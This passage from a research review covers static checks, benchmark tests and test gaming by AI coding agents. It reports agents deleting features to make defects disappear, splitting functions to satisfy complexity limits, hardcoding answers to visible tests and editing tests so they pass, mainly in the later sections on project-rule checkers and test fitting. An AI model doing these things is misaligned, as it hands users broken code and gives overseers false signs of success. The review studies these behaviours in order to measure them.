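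*SWE-agent* (2024) describes an early coding agent with a linter built into its editing command. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as an extra bracket or wrong indentation, the harness discarded the edit and showed the model the error, with the code before and after the edit. The model then tried again. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 18.0% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite with the linter and 15.0% without it. It fixed 10.3% when it had no editing command and had to change files through ordinary shell commands.

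With the check, the agent fixed only nine more bugs, which could be chance, but the records of its runs suggest that the check was needed. On the full SWE-bench, 51.7% of runs contained at least one failed edit. The agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually making an edit successfully, but that fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the agent's failures on SWE-bench Lite.

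Stronger models seem to need this help much less. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that the mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model only a general shell. That is close to the setup that did worst in 2024, yet Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent in the experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Three Claude models repaired code in ten open-source projects without a compiler or any way to run the tests. Wynter then built the repairs that had removed the original defect. All 283 repairs in Java, TypeScript and Python compiled, but 50 of the 568 in C++ and Rust did not. In Rust, the agents had called nonexistent functions or broken the language's rules about sharing data between threads. Such code can still follow the language's grammar, so a syntax checker would accept it.

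Wynter built only the finished repairs, so the agents may have made and corrected syntax errors along the way. Still, judging by these results, a syntax checker has little to catch when a current model edits code in a popular language.

Smaller models make more basic mistakes. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected programs that seven older or smaller models wrote for 1,651 contest problems. For the same problems, 23,416 programs failed to compile in Rust, 12,304 in C, 9,953 in C++ and 6,996 in Java. All the models, including GPT-4.1-mini, often left variables undeclared, omitted imports and mismatched types. Most of these mistakes get past a syntax checker and take a compiler or type checker to find.

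### Compilers and type checkers

A type checker can find errors that an edit causes elsewhere in the code. Suppose an agent changes the shop's averaging function so that callers must also pass the number of decimal places. Three pages of the website still call it the old way. The agent hasn't edited those pages and may not test them, but a type checker reports all three calls.

Code editors use a language server, a program that tracks where a project defines and uses each name and what type it has. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) argues that agents need the same information, because an edit that looks right can change the wrong definition or break an assumption about types elsewhere.

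After a relevant edit, the harness in *openJiuwen* (2026) automatically collects the language server's error messages, ranks them, removes duplicates, limits how many can come from one file, and adds the rest to the model's context. Anthropic's plugins for Claude Code work similarly.

Whether the model can fix an error depends on what the error message contains. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) tested a technique that checks code while a model translates it between languages. The technique was tried on C programs that a simpler one had failed to translate into Rust. It succeeded on 54.4% of those whose failed translation called a method the type doesn't have, and 50.0% of those whose failed translation changed an immutable variable. In both cases, the message points to a line where the model can fix the error.

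In translations from JavaScript to TypeScript, the most common error was a missing type declaration, and the method rescued only 19.5% of those cases. Rescue rates were also low where the right type depended on how the rest of the program used a value.

Wrong answers are even harder to fix, as in Adnan and Kuhn's experiments. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models working on programming puzzles also corrected syntax errors and crashes more easily than faulty logic.

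There is little evidence on whether showing agents type errors leads them to fix more bugs. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without a language server, but on only six bug fixes and six renaming tasks, with two or three attempts at each. The projects were small libraries that the models had probably seen in training. The researchers also had to replace their first language server partway through because it missed too many uses of a name.

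Judging by the builds in Wynter's study, agents that received the compiler's errors and corrected every one would have rescued about 9% of the C++ and Rust repairs, and none of those in Java or TypeScript. This is a rough upper limit on what agents could gain. The Python check covered only syntax and undefined names, so it may have missed some type errors. An agent that runs a project's tests in a compiled language already gets the compiler's errors, because the tests can't start until the code compiles. A separate type checker can therefore add more in Python, if the project declares its types.

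### Linters

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o reports from Pylint, a general Python linter, and Bandit, which looks for security problems in Python code. The model first wrote programs for 470 short tasks. Then, for up to ten rounds, the researchers marked some of the flagged lines, added the warnings and asked for a corrected version. They kept the new version if it scored at least as well as the old one. The score counted the remaining warnings, with security warnings weighted more heavily, and a program that failed its tests got the lowest possible score.

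The table shows the percentage of programs with at least one warning of each kind when the model received two warnings per round.

| Kind of warning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as naming and missing documentation | 85.9 | 18.2 |
| Suspicious code, such as an error handler that catches everything | 56.9 | 12.8 |
| Security | 45.1 | 13.4 |
| Probable errors | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The smallest improvement was in the probable errors, which matter most for whether a program works. Many of these were imports that Pylint couldn't find. Some may have been false alarms, since Pylint also reports an import when the package isn't installed on the machine.

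The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.6%. But when a program failed, the researchers included details of the failure in the next prompt, so the gain may have come from the test results and not the linters. In 5% of rounds, the new version had more security flaws than the one before.

One of the paper's examples shows how a change can remove a warning but break the code. A function counted the rows in a database table by pasting the table's name into the query, and Bandit warned that an attacker could exploit this. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, giving `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`. The new query always fails, although Blyth and colleagues describe the problem as resolved. SQLite, the database in the example, accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names. The function catches the error and prints it, and the user gets no count.

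A test would expose this, and the scoring rule would then reject the new version if the old one had passed. But if both failed, the rule kept the one with fewer warnings, and nearly two-thirds of the programs failed their tests at the start.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested how well such gains hold up. After reviewing 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, Kadam re-ran ten techniques, including a loop based on the one by Blyth and colleagues, on four models. Many earlier studies had compared a loop that uses several model calls with a single attempt. Kadam added a comparison with the same number of calls as the loop, in which the model writes four separate programs and the software discards those that fail the public tests, then picks the remaining program with the least serious warnings.

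With four calls, the loop removed 61 to 64% of the maintainability warnings that remained after a single attempt, and it left fewer warnings than the comparison. But it did no better on measures that the linters do not calculate. A model acting as judge rated the loop's code less readable and maintainable than the comparison's for all four models, and the code was about equally complex. So a linter was at least as useful for choosing among finished programs as for telling the model what to change.

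The loop did not make programs more correct either. Compared with a single attempt, it lowered scores on an extended version of HumanEval by 5 to 10 percentage points for three models and raised them by 3.6 points for the weakest model. It made no detectable difference on contest problems published after the models' training, which they can't have memorised.

Kadam also tested the loop on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in whole code bases, giving agents linter feedback between complete runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run and 66.2% after up to four runs with feedback. Kadam calculated the uncertainty for four models, and only this drop was too large to attribute to chance. Of the 13 models tested, 11 did worse with feedback, and the average change across all 13 was a drop of 2.5 percentage points. Warnings between complete runs may do more harm than warnings after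 each edit, because the agent returns to work it had treated as finished. But these results give no reason to expect that an ordinary linter will lead to more working code.

### Security analysers

A security analyser looks for faults that ordinary tests seldom cover, so it might help even where a linter doesn't. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep after each line as a model wrote code. When Semgrep raised a warning, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommended alternative to the prompt, and let the model continue.

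They tested this on three sets of Python tasks. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models. The first column gives the percentage of working but insecure programs that at least one of two analysers flagged, and the other columns give percentages of all tasks.

| Tasks | Insecure programs flagged | Working, without warnings | Working, with warnings | Working and secure, without warnings | Working and secure, with warnings |
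|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 93.8 | 96.3 | 82.2 | 52.5 | 64.4 |
| SecEvalPlus | 4.2 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| BaxBench | 32.4 | 65.9 | 48.0 | 38.9 | 28.6 |

RiskyPy is the most favourable case, because its tasks were chosen for having solutions that analysers tend to flag. On these tasks, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 12 percentage points, even though more programs stopped working. Another model judged which programs were secure, and its judgments are uncertain, since two human experts who checked 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

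The method used 1.7 times as many output tokens as writing the program once. A loop that sent the analyser's report back after each complete program did slightly better, at 66.2%, but used 9.8 times as many. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own work without an analyser reached 63.5% and used 18.3 times as many. The analyser therefore mainly saved tokens, but running Semgrep after every line made DeepSeek take several times as long as it did without guidance.

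On SecEvalPlus, the gain from the analysers was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the working programs failed a security test, but few contained a pattern that the analysers detect.

On BaxBench, Semgrep's warnings led models to break working web applications. The benchmark's tasks require an application to accept connections from other machines. Semgrep warns about the setting that allows this, because it can expose a server meant to be private. The models had instructions to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the warning appeared and the original application had worked. Other machines could then no longer connect to the application. Fewer attacks succeeded, partly because attackers could not connect.

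Human developers usually ignore false alarms, which leaves the program working, and the models sometimes did the same. Many of the tasks required a program to open web addresses supplied by its users. When Semgrep flagged this, DeepSeek kept the code in about half the cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that telling the model to ignore bad advice is not enough, and that someone should filter out warnings that contradict the task. They also suggest letting the model justify the flagged code instead of changing it.

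The type of repair also mattered. Semgrep flags Python's standard tool for reading XML files, and a model can fix this by switching to a safer tool with the same functions. Semgrep also flags `eval`, a function that runs any text as code, and fixing that often requires restructuring the program. DeepSeek made the program both working and secure in 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke none. The older Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in two of 63 and broke 23. Neither of the two Qwen models tested significantly increased the number of secure, working programs on any of the three sets.

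Counting warnings greatly overstates how much these methods improve security. On RiskyPy, four methods that used an analyser were each tested with three models, and in all 12 cases they significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings. When the judge decided which programs were secure, only two of the 12 results were significant. In Kadam's experiments, the linter loop produced fewer security warnings than choosing the best of four programs, but when security was measured with tests and real attacks, the two methods did not detectably differ for any of the four models.

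### Complexity reports

Long functions with many branches are hard to test and change, but an agent that only has to pass its tests has little reason to avoid them. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) used cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, to identify functions that had become too complicated. The shop's averaging function has one path, and a check for the empty list would add a second. After each turn that changed code, the agent received a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them.

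Chapados and colleagues also wanted to know whether the measurements mattered or whether any regular reminder would do. They compared five conditions:

- no messages
- a reminder with the same instructions but no measurements
- complexity reports
- reports of changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run
- both kinds of report

Four models attempted three sets of long tasks under each condition. In Commit0, agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they extend their own program to meet three to eight successive specifications. In SWE-EVO, they update a published project to its next release.

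To measure structure, the researchers gave each function a weight of *c*√*n*, where *c* is its complexity and *n* its number of lines. They defined "erosion" as the share of total weight in functions with *c* above 10. The table shows the results on SlopCodeBench.

| Model | Erosion with reminder only (%) | Change with complexity reports (points) | Change in hidden tests passed with both reports (points, 95% interval) |
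|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.0 | −42.8 | −2.4 (−6.1 to 1.2) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.0 | −52.9 | 0.0 (−3.1 to 3.2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.6 | −4.5 | −5.8 (−15.9 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.6 | −69.2 | −2.8 (−6.3 to 0.8) |

The complexity reports removed almost all the erosion that remained after the reminder. For Claude Haiku 5.5, however, most of the reduction came from the reminder alone, which lowered erosion by 38 points without any measurements. The reports also lowered erosion for every model on Commit0, by 7 to 27 points. On SWE-EVO, where most of the code already existed, the changes were tiny.

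An agent can meet the limit without simplifying anything. If it splits a function with 12 paths into three smaller ones, erosion falls even though the program makes the same decisions. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8 to 18% of the improvement then remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3 to 46% on Commit0. Splitting functions can still make code easier to read. The total number of branches also fell by 14 to 21% for these models on SlopCodeBench, so some of the simplification there was real.

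The simpler code was not detectably more correct. Across the four models, the hidden-test pass rate rose by an average of 3.1 points on Commit0 and fell by an average of 1.7 points on SlopCodeBench, but both uncertainty intervals included zero. A second statistical model and an analysis that counted missing results as failures both suggested a small loss on SlopCodeBench.

Chapados and colleagues expect the benefit to appear in larger programs that agents extend over longer periods, but they have not tested this. They note that agents misread specifications and overlook special cases even in simple functions. The shop's averaging function, for example, is very simple but still rounds the wrong way. Two of the three researchers work at Nera Software, but their control conditions and their check for split functions make their result look less impressive, which is a reason to trust it.

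### Checks for a project's own rules

Many projects have rules that no general-purpose checker contains. For example, a project may forbid its database code from depending on its web pages, or require a test with every new command. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI wrote such rules into its own linters. Wynter's study, the source of the compilation figures above, also measured how much agents gain from a checker that enforces a project's own rules.

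Wynter prepared 25 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for approval), each adding a small feature, and planted 31 defects in them, most of which broke a project rule. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each worked on every pull request in Claude Code, five times per condition. In one condition, the agent had to review the changes and fix any problems by itself. In another, it received findings from a commercial checker, CodeAssure, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but not the code for it. Another condition left out the warning that CodeAssure gives when an agent has deleted a newly added file.

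A run counted as a repair only if all the defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The table shows the percentage of the 125 runs that counted as repairs and, in brackets, the number of runs in which the agent removed the feature's files or undid the change.

| Model | Alone | With findings but no deletion warning | With findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
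| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 (13) | 54 (19) | 69 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46 (31) | 70 (29) | 90 (2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 (44) | 85 (17) | 93 (0) |

The complete set of findings raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. Without the findings, the models repaired the code in 14 or 15 of 15 runs when the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. When the defect broke a rule about how the parts of a project may fit together, they succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the findings, but in 35 to 45 with them, counted before checking that the code compiled. So the models could usually make the repair once they knew about the rule.

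The quickest way to remove a defect is to delete the feature that contains it. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, did this most often when working alone. Counting every defect that disappeared as a repair would have put its repair rate at 80%, but the true rate was 45%. The deletion warning stopped most of these removals but did not prevent every kind. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file and deleted only the function that checked the user's input, even though that check was the purpose of the change.

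A checker can also mislead an agent by reporting only some of the errors. One pull request had broken four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired all four calls every time it worked without CodeAssure's findings, but in four of its five runs with them, it fixed only the reported call. The two larger models avoided the problem by changing the function itself.

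Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which makes the checker, and the paper discloses this. The same team created the defects and the software that scored the repairs, although it wrote the scoring rules before the runs and the scoring software does not use the checker. The larger problem is that the team had configured CodeAssure with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke, while agents working alone had to infer the rules or find them in the projects' own instruction files. Those agents also did not get the second session that CodeAssure's findings could trigger. The study therefore gives good evidence that agents benefit from being told which rule they have broken, but it can't show that CodeAssure is better than a linter with the same rules.

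Nine free tools, including Semgrep, Pylint and the Rust compiler, found 8 of the 31 defects with their standard settings. The Rust build found six of those, partly because some projects had written their rules into their build settings. Several of the other tools accept custom rules, so a team that first wrote its own could get some of the same benefit without a commercial checker.

### Proof checkers

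A proof checker is the strictest kind of static check. It accepts a program only with a proof that the program meets a formal statement of what it should do. For the shop's averaging function, let *n* be the number of ratings, *S* their sum and *r* the result. If there are no ratings, *r* must be 0. Otherwise it must satisfy

2*nr* ≤ 2*S* + *n* < 2*n*(*r* + 1)

For ratings of 2 and 3, *n* is 2 and *S* is 5, so the condition becomes 4*r* ≤ 12 < 4*r* + 4, which only 3 satisfies. Python's `round` returns 2, so the faulty function can't be proved correct, even if nobody thought to test those two ratings. A proof covers every possible list, which no set of tests can do.

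Some programming languages let programmers write such statements in the code. In Eiffel, a function can have a precondition, which its inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which its result must meet. A tool called AutoProof tries to prove that the code satisfies them. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) describes a system in which a model repairs Eiffel functions using AutoProof's error messages. The prompt requires the model to copy the precondition and postcondition exactly, which prevents it from making the proof easier by weakening what must be proved.

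Agents have used a check this strict in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, nobody has to trust the agents or read the whole proof. A reader only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem, whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on for more than three centuries.

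Ordinary software seldom starts with a settled specification. A customer who asks for a website describes a few typical cases and leaves the rest to the programmer. To write a formal specification, somebody has to decide what should happen in every other case, and then revise the specification whenever the customer wants something new. Most programs also depend on databases, browsers and other companies' services, so a proof about the whole website would need a formal description of each. Some requirements, such as ease of use, have no obvious formal version. Programmers have therefore used full proofs mainly for components whose purpose is stable and whose failures are serious, such as compilers and the cores of some operating systems.

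A formal statement can also be wrong. Suppose it required only that the shop's result lie within half a point of the true average. Both 2 and 3 are within half a point of 2.5, so a proof checker would accept the faulty rounding. Agents could write the statements themselves, which would save much of the work, but an agent that misreads the request can repeat the mistake in the statement, just as it can in its own tests.

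## What a passing test suite leaves unchecked

Tests written by a project's own developers avoid most of the problems with an agent's own tests. But even if the agent doesn't try to game them, they cover only the cases the developers thought of. To find out what the tests miss, researchers have checked passing code in other ways, such as asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept it.

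### Maintainers' verdicts on passing changes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four open-source maintainers to review 296 changes that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Most of the changes had passed the hidden tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

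The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. On average, they rated these fixes as about 90% of the way to an acceptable change, so many of their objections must have been to details.

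METR therefore scored the agents relative to the human fixes. A model scores 50%, for example, if the maintainers would merge its changes half as often as the human fixes. On this scale, the agents' scores were on average 24 points higher from the hidden tests than from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the maintainers would have merged roughly 40% of the agents' passing changes, compared with 68% of the human ones. The results were similar under a lower standard, which counted any passing change that was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

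The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes did not resolve the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could have caught the first two kinds of problem. The technology news site The Decoder notes that many rejections were for functional errors, not style.

The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in the changes that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in code quality.

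Some conditions made the agents look worse than they might in practice. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the change. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems, and newer models may write better code. Other conditions favoured the agents, since METR deleted their leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

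The issues were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. In 2025, METR had compared test results with its own staff's reviews on 18 tasks where the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. That comparison used only one model and no outside maintainers, so the two studies can't show whether the gap grows with the size of the change.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject a correct change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the hidden tests and found valid ones for only one of the 27 issues involved. OpenAI found many more faulty tests in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, partly because it chose tasks that were likely to have them. These were the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% had faults in the tests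 or description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' solution. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type declarations. The developers' tests import a helper function they wrote, `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test in the test file can run.

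In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. In one case, SymPy's developers fixed three reported bugs in a function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

There are about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%, yet Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. Some of those passes probably rely on memorized details of the published fixes. OpenAI found an example in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a Django task. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and decided to include it.

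Faulty tests also affect comparisons between agents. If a task's tests reject every ordinary solution, an agent will usually fail whether or not it runs code, so the difference Lin and colleagues measured may be slightly too small. When an agent sees the tests' output, as in the ExecCritic experiments with reference tests, it could also learn from an import error that the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. Adding that function would let the change pass without making the fix any more correct.

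OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34% of the public set). A separate review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

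The second audit also counted tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the true share may be higher.

### Programs that passed before they were finished

Gaps in the tests can hide much more when an agent writes a whole program. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, rebuild ten standard Linux programs in C. The programs ranged from `cat`, which prints files, to `make`, which runs the steps needed to build other software. The agents worked from the user manuals and could not read or run the original programs.

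Before any code was written, one agent turned the manual into a checklist of documented behaviours and wrote tests for each item. It also added the original project's tests where these were public. Another agent designed the program, and a coding agent then implemented one item at a time, running the tests and repairing failures until the whole suite passed. Agents with fresh contexts then compared the program with the manual, looked for security faults and sent it back for repairs. A human operator decided what to do when the manual was unclear.

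Because the tests came from the manual, they could not copy mistakes in the agent's code, the problem Konstantinou and colleagues had measured. But many were weak, and some checked only that the program accepted an option. In `less`, which displays text a page at a time, the agent's code accepted eleven command-line options and then ignored them. The program still passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests, and four rounds of review also missed the fault. In the shop example, a test that called the averaging function without checking the result would pass even if the function ignored the number of decimal places it was given.

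The agent's version of `make` passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of review. But when Shafique and colleagues tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it, they found it could build little more than a simple C program. Adding and debugging the missing features took about another week.

Human-written tests also missed some errors. In `grep`, a text-search tool, the agents had left out an option described in the manual. The original project's test suite, the agents' tests and four rounds of review all missed the omission.

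Better tests could have caught all these faults, but the developers would first have had to know which tests were weak. Shafique and colleagues suggest reviewing the test suite separately to distinguish tests that check an option's effect from those that check only whether the program accepts the option. For a program like `make`, they found that building real software was much stronger evidence of completeness than passing tests based on the manual.

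### Reliability under random input

Shafique and colleagues then measured reliability with fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input and counts a failure when it crashes or hangs. They had forbidden the agents to use fuzz testing during development so that it would be an independent check. They first ran 4,280 random test cases, with inputs of up to 100 megabytes, and then used AFL++, which tracks the parts of a program each input reaches and further changes the inputs that reach new parts. They ran the same tests on the latest human-written versions of the ten programs.

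After tracing each failure to its cause, they counted 19 in the human-written programs (15 crashes and four hangs) and five in the agents' programs (two crashes and three hangs).

Both crashes and one of the hangs in the agents' programs came from existing libraries that the human-written versions also used. Another hang affected both versions of the calculator `dc` when random input made them compute a number with hundreds of thousands of digits.

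The agents caused the remaining hang. Their version of `ptx`, which builds an index of the words in a text, used an algorithm whose work grew with the square of the text's length when the text had no line breaks. A 2.6-megabyte file took more than ten minutes. The agents chose this algorithm despite instructions to avoid needlessly inefficient ones.

These results are good evidence that agents can write C programs that withstand malformed input. But fuzz testing doesn't check whether a program gives the right answer, and a program with fewer features has fewer ways to crash. The human-written version of `dash`, a command shell, crashed on an unusual nested command. The agents' version didn't support that kind of command, so it reported a syntax error instead of crashing. Their version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoided one crash by not adopting the user's language settings, but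 it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt.

The study also doesn't show how much of this reliability came from writing the tests first, because it had no comparison group that wrote them later or not at all. Further review after the tests mattered, since during the security review of `less`, a memory-checking tool reported more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory, which can make a program behave unpredictably. Claude may also have seen the original programs in training, although Shafique and colleagues noticed no marked similarities in the code.

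### Qualities that tests seldom measure

A test with a large file and a time limit would have caught the slow indexing in `ptx`. Speed and security can be measured, but many test suites barely cover them. Kadam compared 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote code that was more secure and maintainable but not more efficient. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks.

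Readability and fit with the rest of a project are harder to test because they may have no effect on what the program does. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is meant to grade them too. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. The table shows how the benchmark checks these criteria.

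| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the change do the job? | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's choice of names and wording |
| Does it build, follow the lint rules and leave existing features working? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Are the agent's own tests meaningful? | The tests must fail on the original code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines changed, sometimes with a model's assessment |
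| Is it readable, well designed and consistent with the project? | A model's assessment against written criteria |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it passes all the hidden tests. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets and their weights.

One task from the C++ project jsonschema was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is correct, so a test of it would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had therefore made it a requirement for accepting the code that the whole warning be printed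 through the function. The model's code is likely to cause a bug later, though a reviewer might call the ​problem a matter of style.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. For example, an agent may fix a bug in the part of the program that the bug report mentions but miss the same bug in a similar part. Claude Code made this kind of mistake in Liu and colleagues' qutebrowser task. A hidden test can catch such an omission if its writer thought to check the other places.

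Models that had similar scores on version 1.1 score further apart on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks became larger and the requirements stricter at the same time, so it is unclear how much of each drop was due to a lack of thoroughness.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero and no attempt can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts met all the blockers. The rest may have failed because of incorrect behaviour, poor design or both, but the overall score doesn't show which.

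FrontierCode's grades also depend partly on a model's judgement. The maintainers wrote the criteria but do not read every change that agents submit. To reduce errors, the task authors tried to get incomplete solutions past the criteria and checked that valid alternatives would pass.

Cognition's reviewers also found overlooked edge cases in changes that the projects had already merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own. During one automated review, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

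## How often agents fit their code to the tests

Gaps in the tests let faulty code through even if the agent hasn't noticed them. But an agent that can read the tests can also write code just to pass them, and one that can edit the tests can change what they require. Published rates of this behaviour range from under 1% of attempts to over 90%. Much of the variation arises because researchers count different things and put agents in different situations.

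### Incomplete code, specialised code and interference

Suppose the shop's tests check the averaging function only with ratings of 4 and 4. An agent uses Python's ordinary rounding without accounting for halves, and its code passes. It has written incomplete code, which is an honest attempt that works only in the cases tested. Now suppose the tests also include ratings of 2 and 3, and the function fails because it returns 2 instead of 3. If the agent adds a line that returns 3 for exactly those ratings, it has written specialised code. If it changes the test to expect 2, or deletes the test, it has interfered with the tests.

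In each case, the function is wrong but the tests pass. Better tests would expose incomplete code, and tests the agent can't see would usually expose code specialised to the visible ones, but an agent that edits tests can edit the better ones too. Researchers mostly reserve the terms "cheating" and "reward hacking" for specialised code and interference with the tests.

A common way to look for cheating is to count programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result alone is not evidence of cheating, because ordinary mistakes also produce it. For example, one model in the study had to add up periods of time that might overlap. It wrote a general method that handled overlaps incorrectly, which passed because no visible test contained an overlap but would fail hidden tests that did. On another problem, the same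 model had to calculate a total from a list of numbers. It returned stored answers for the two lists in the visible tests and 0 for any other list. This program would also fail hidden tests, but because it was written to fit the visible ones.

Telling such programs apart requires reading them. Khalifa and colleagues used a small model to do this, and its judgments matched those of human readers on 75 to 97% of the programs, depending on the model that wrote them and the set of problems.

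*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) supports the objection. The researchers ran three commercial agents on 154 contest problems and hid some of the tests from them. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The researchers read these solutions and found that seven were cheating and four were honest mistakes, such as a slow algorithm or a missed edge case. The other three were heuristics, rough methods that give the right answer for many inputs but not all. Heuristics fall between incomplete and specialised code, since a programmer might write one as a best effort or because it fits the tests. Three more heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones.

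The rate also depends on which solutions are counted. Of all Claude Code's solutions to the problems with sound tests, 4.2% passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of only those that passed the visible tests, 8.7% failed a hidden one. Khalifa and colleagues prefer to count only solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that can't pass any would seem not to fit its code to them. But Gabor and colleagues found code that was specialised to the tests and still failed the visible ones, which that method would miss.

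### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the request, so any program that passes has violated the request and needs no individual judgment. The researchers had a model alter the tests of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 contest problems in two ways. In one version, the model changed a single expected value, as if the correct average of two ratings of 4 were 5. In the other, it added a check that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the developers' own fix failed the altered tests.

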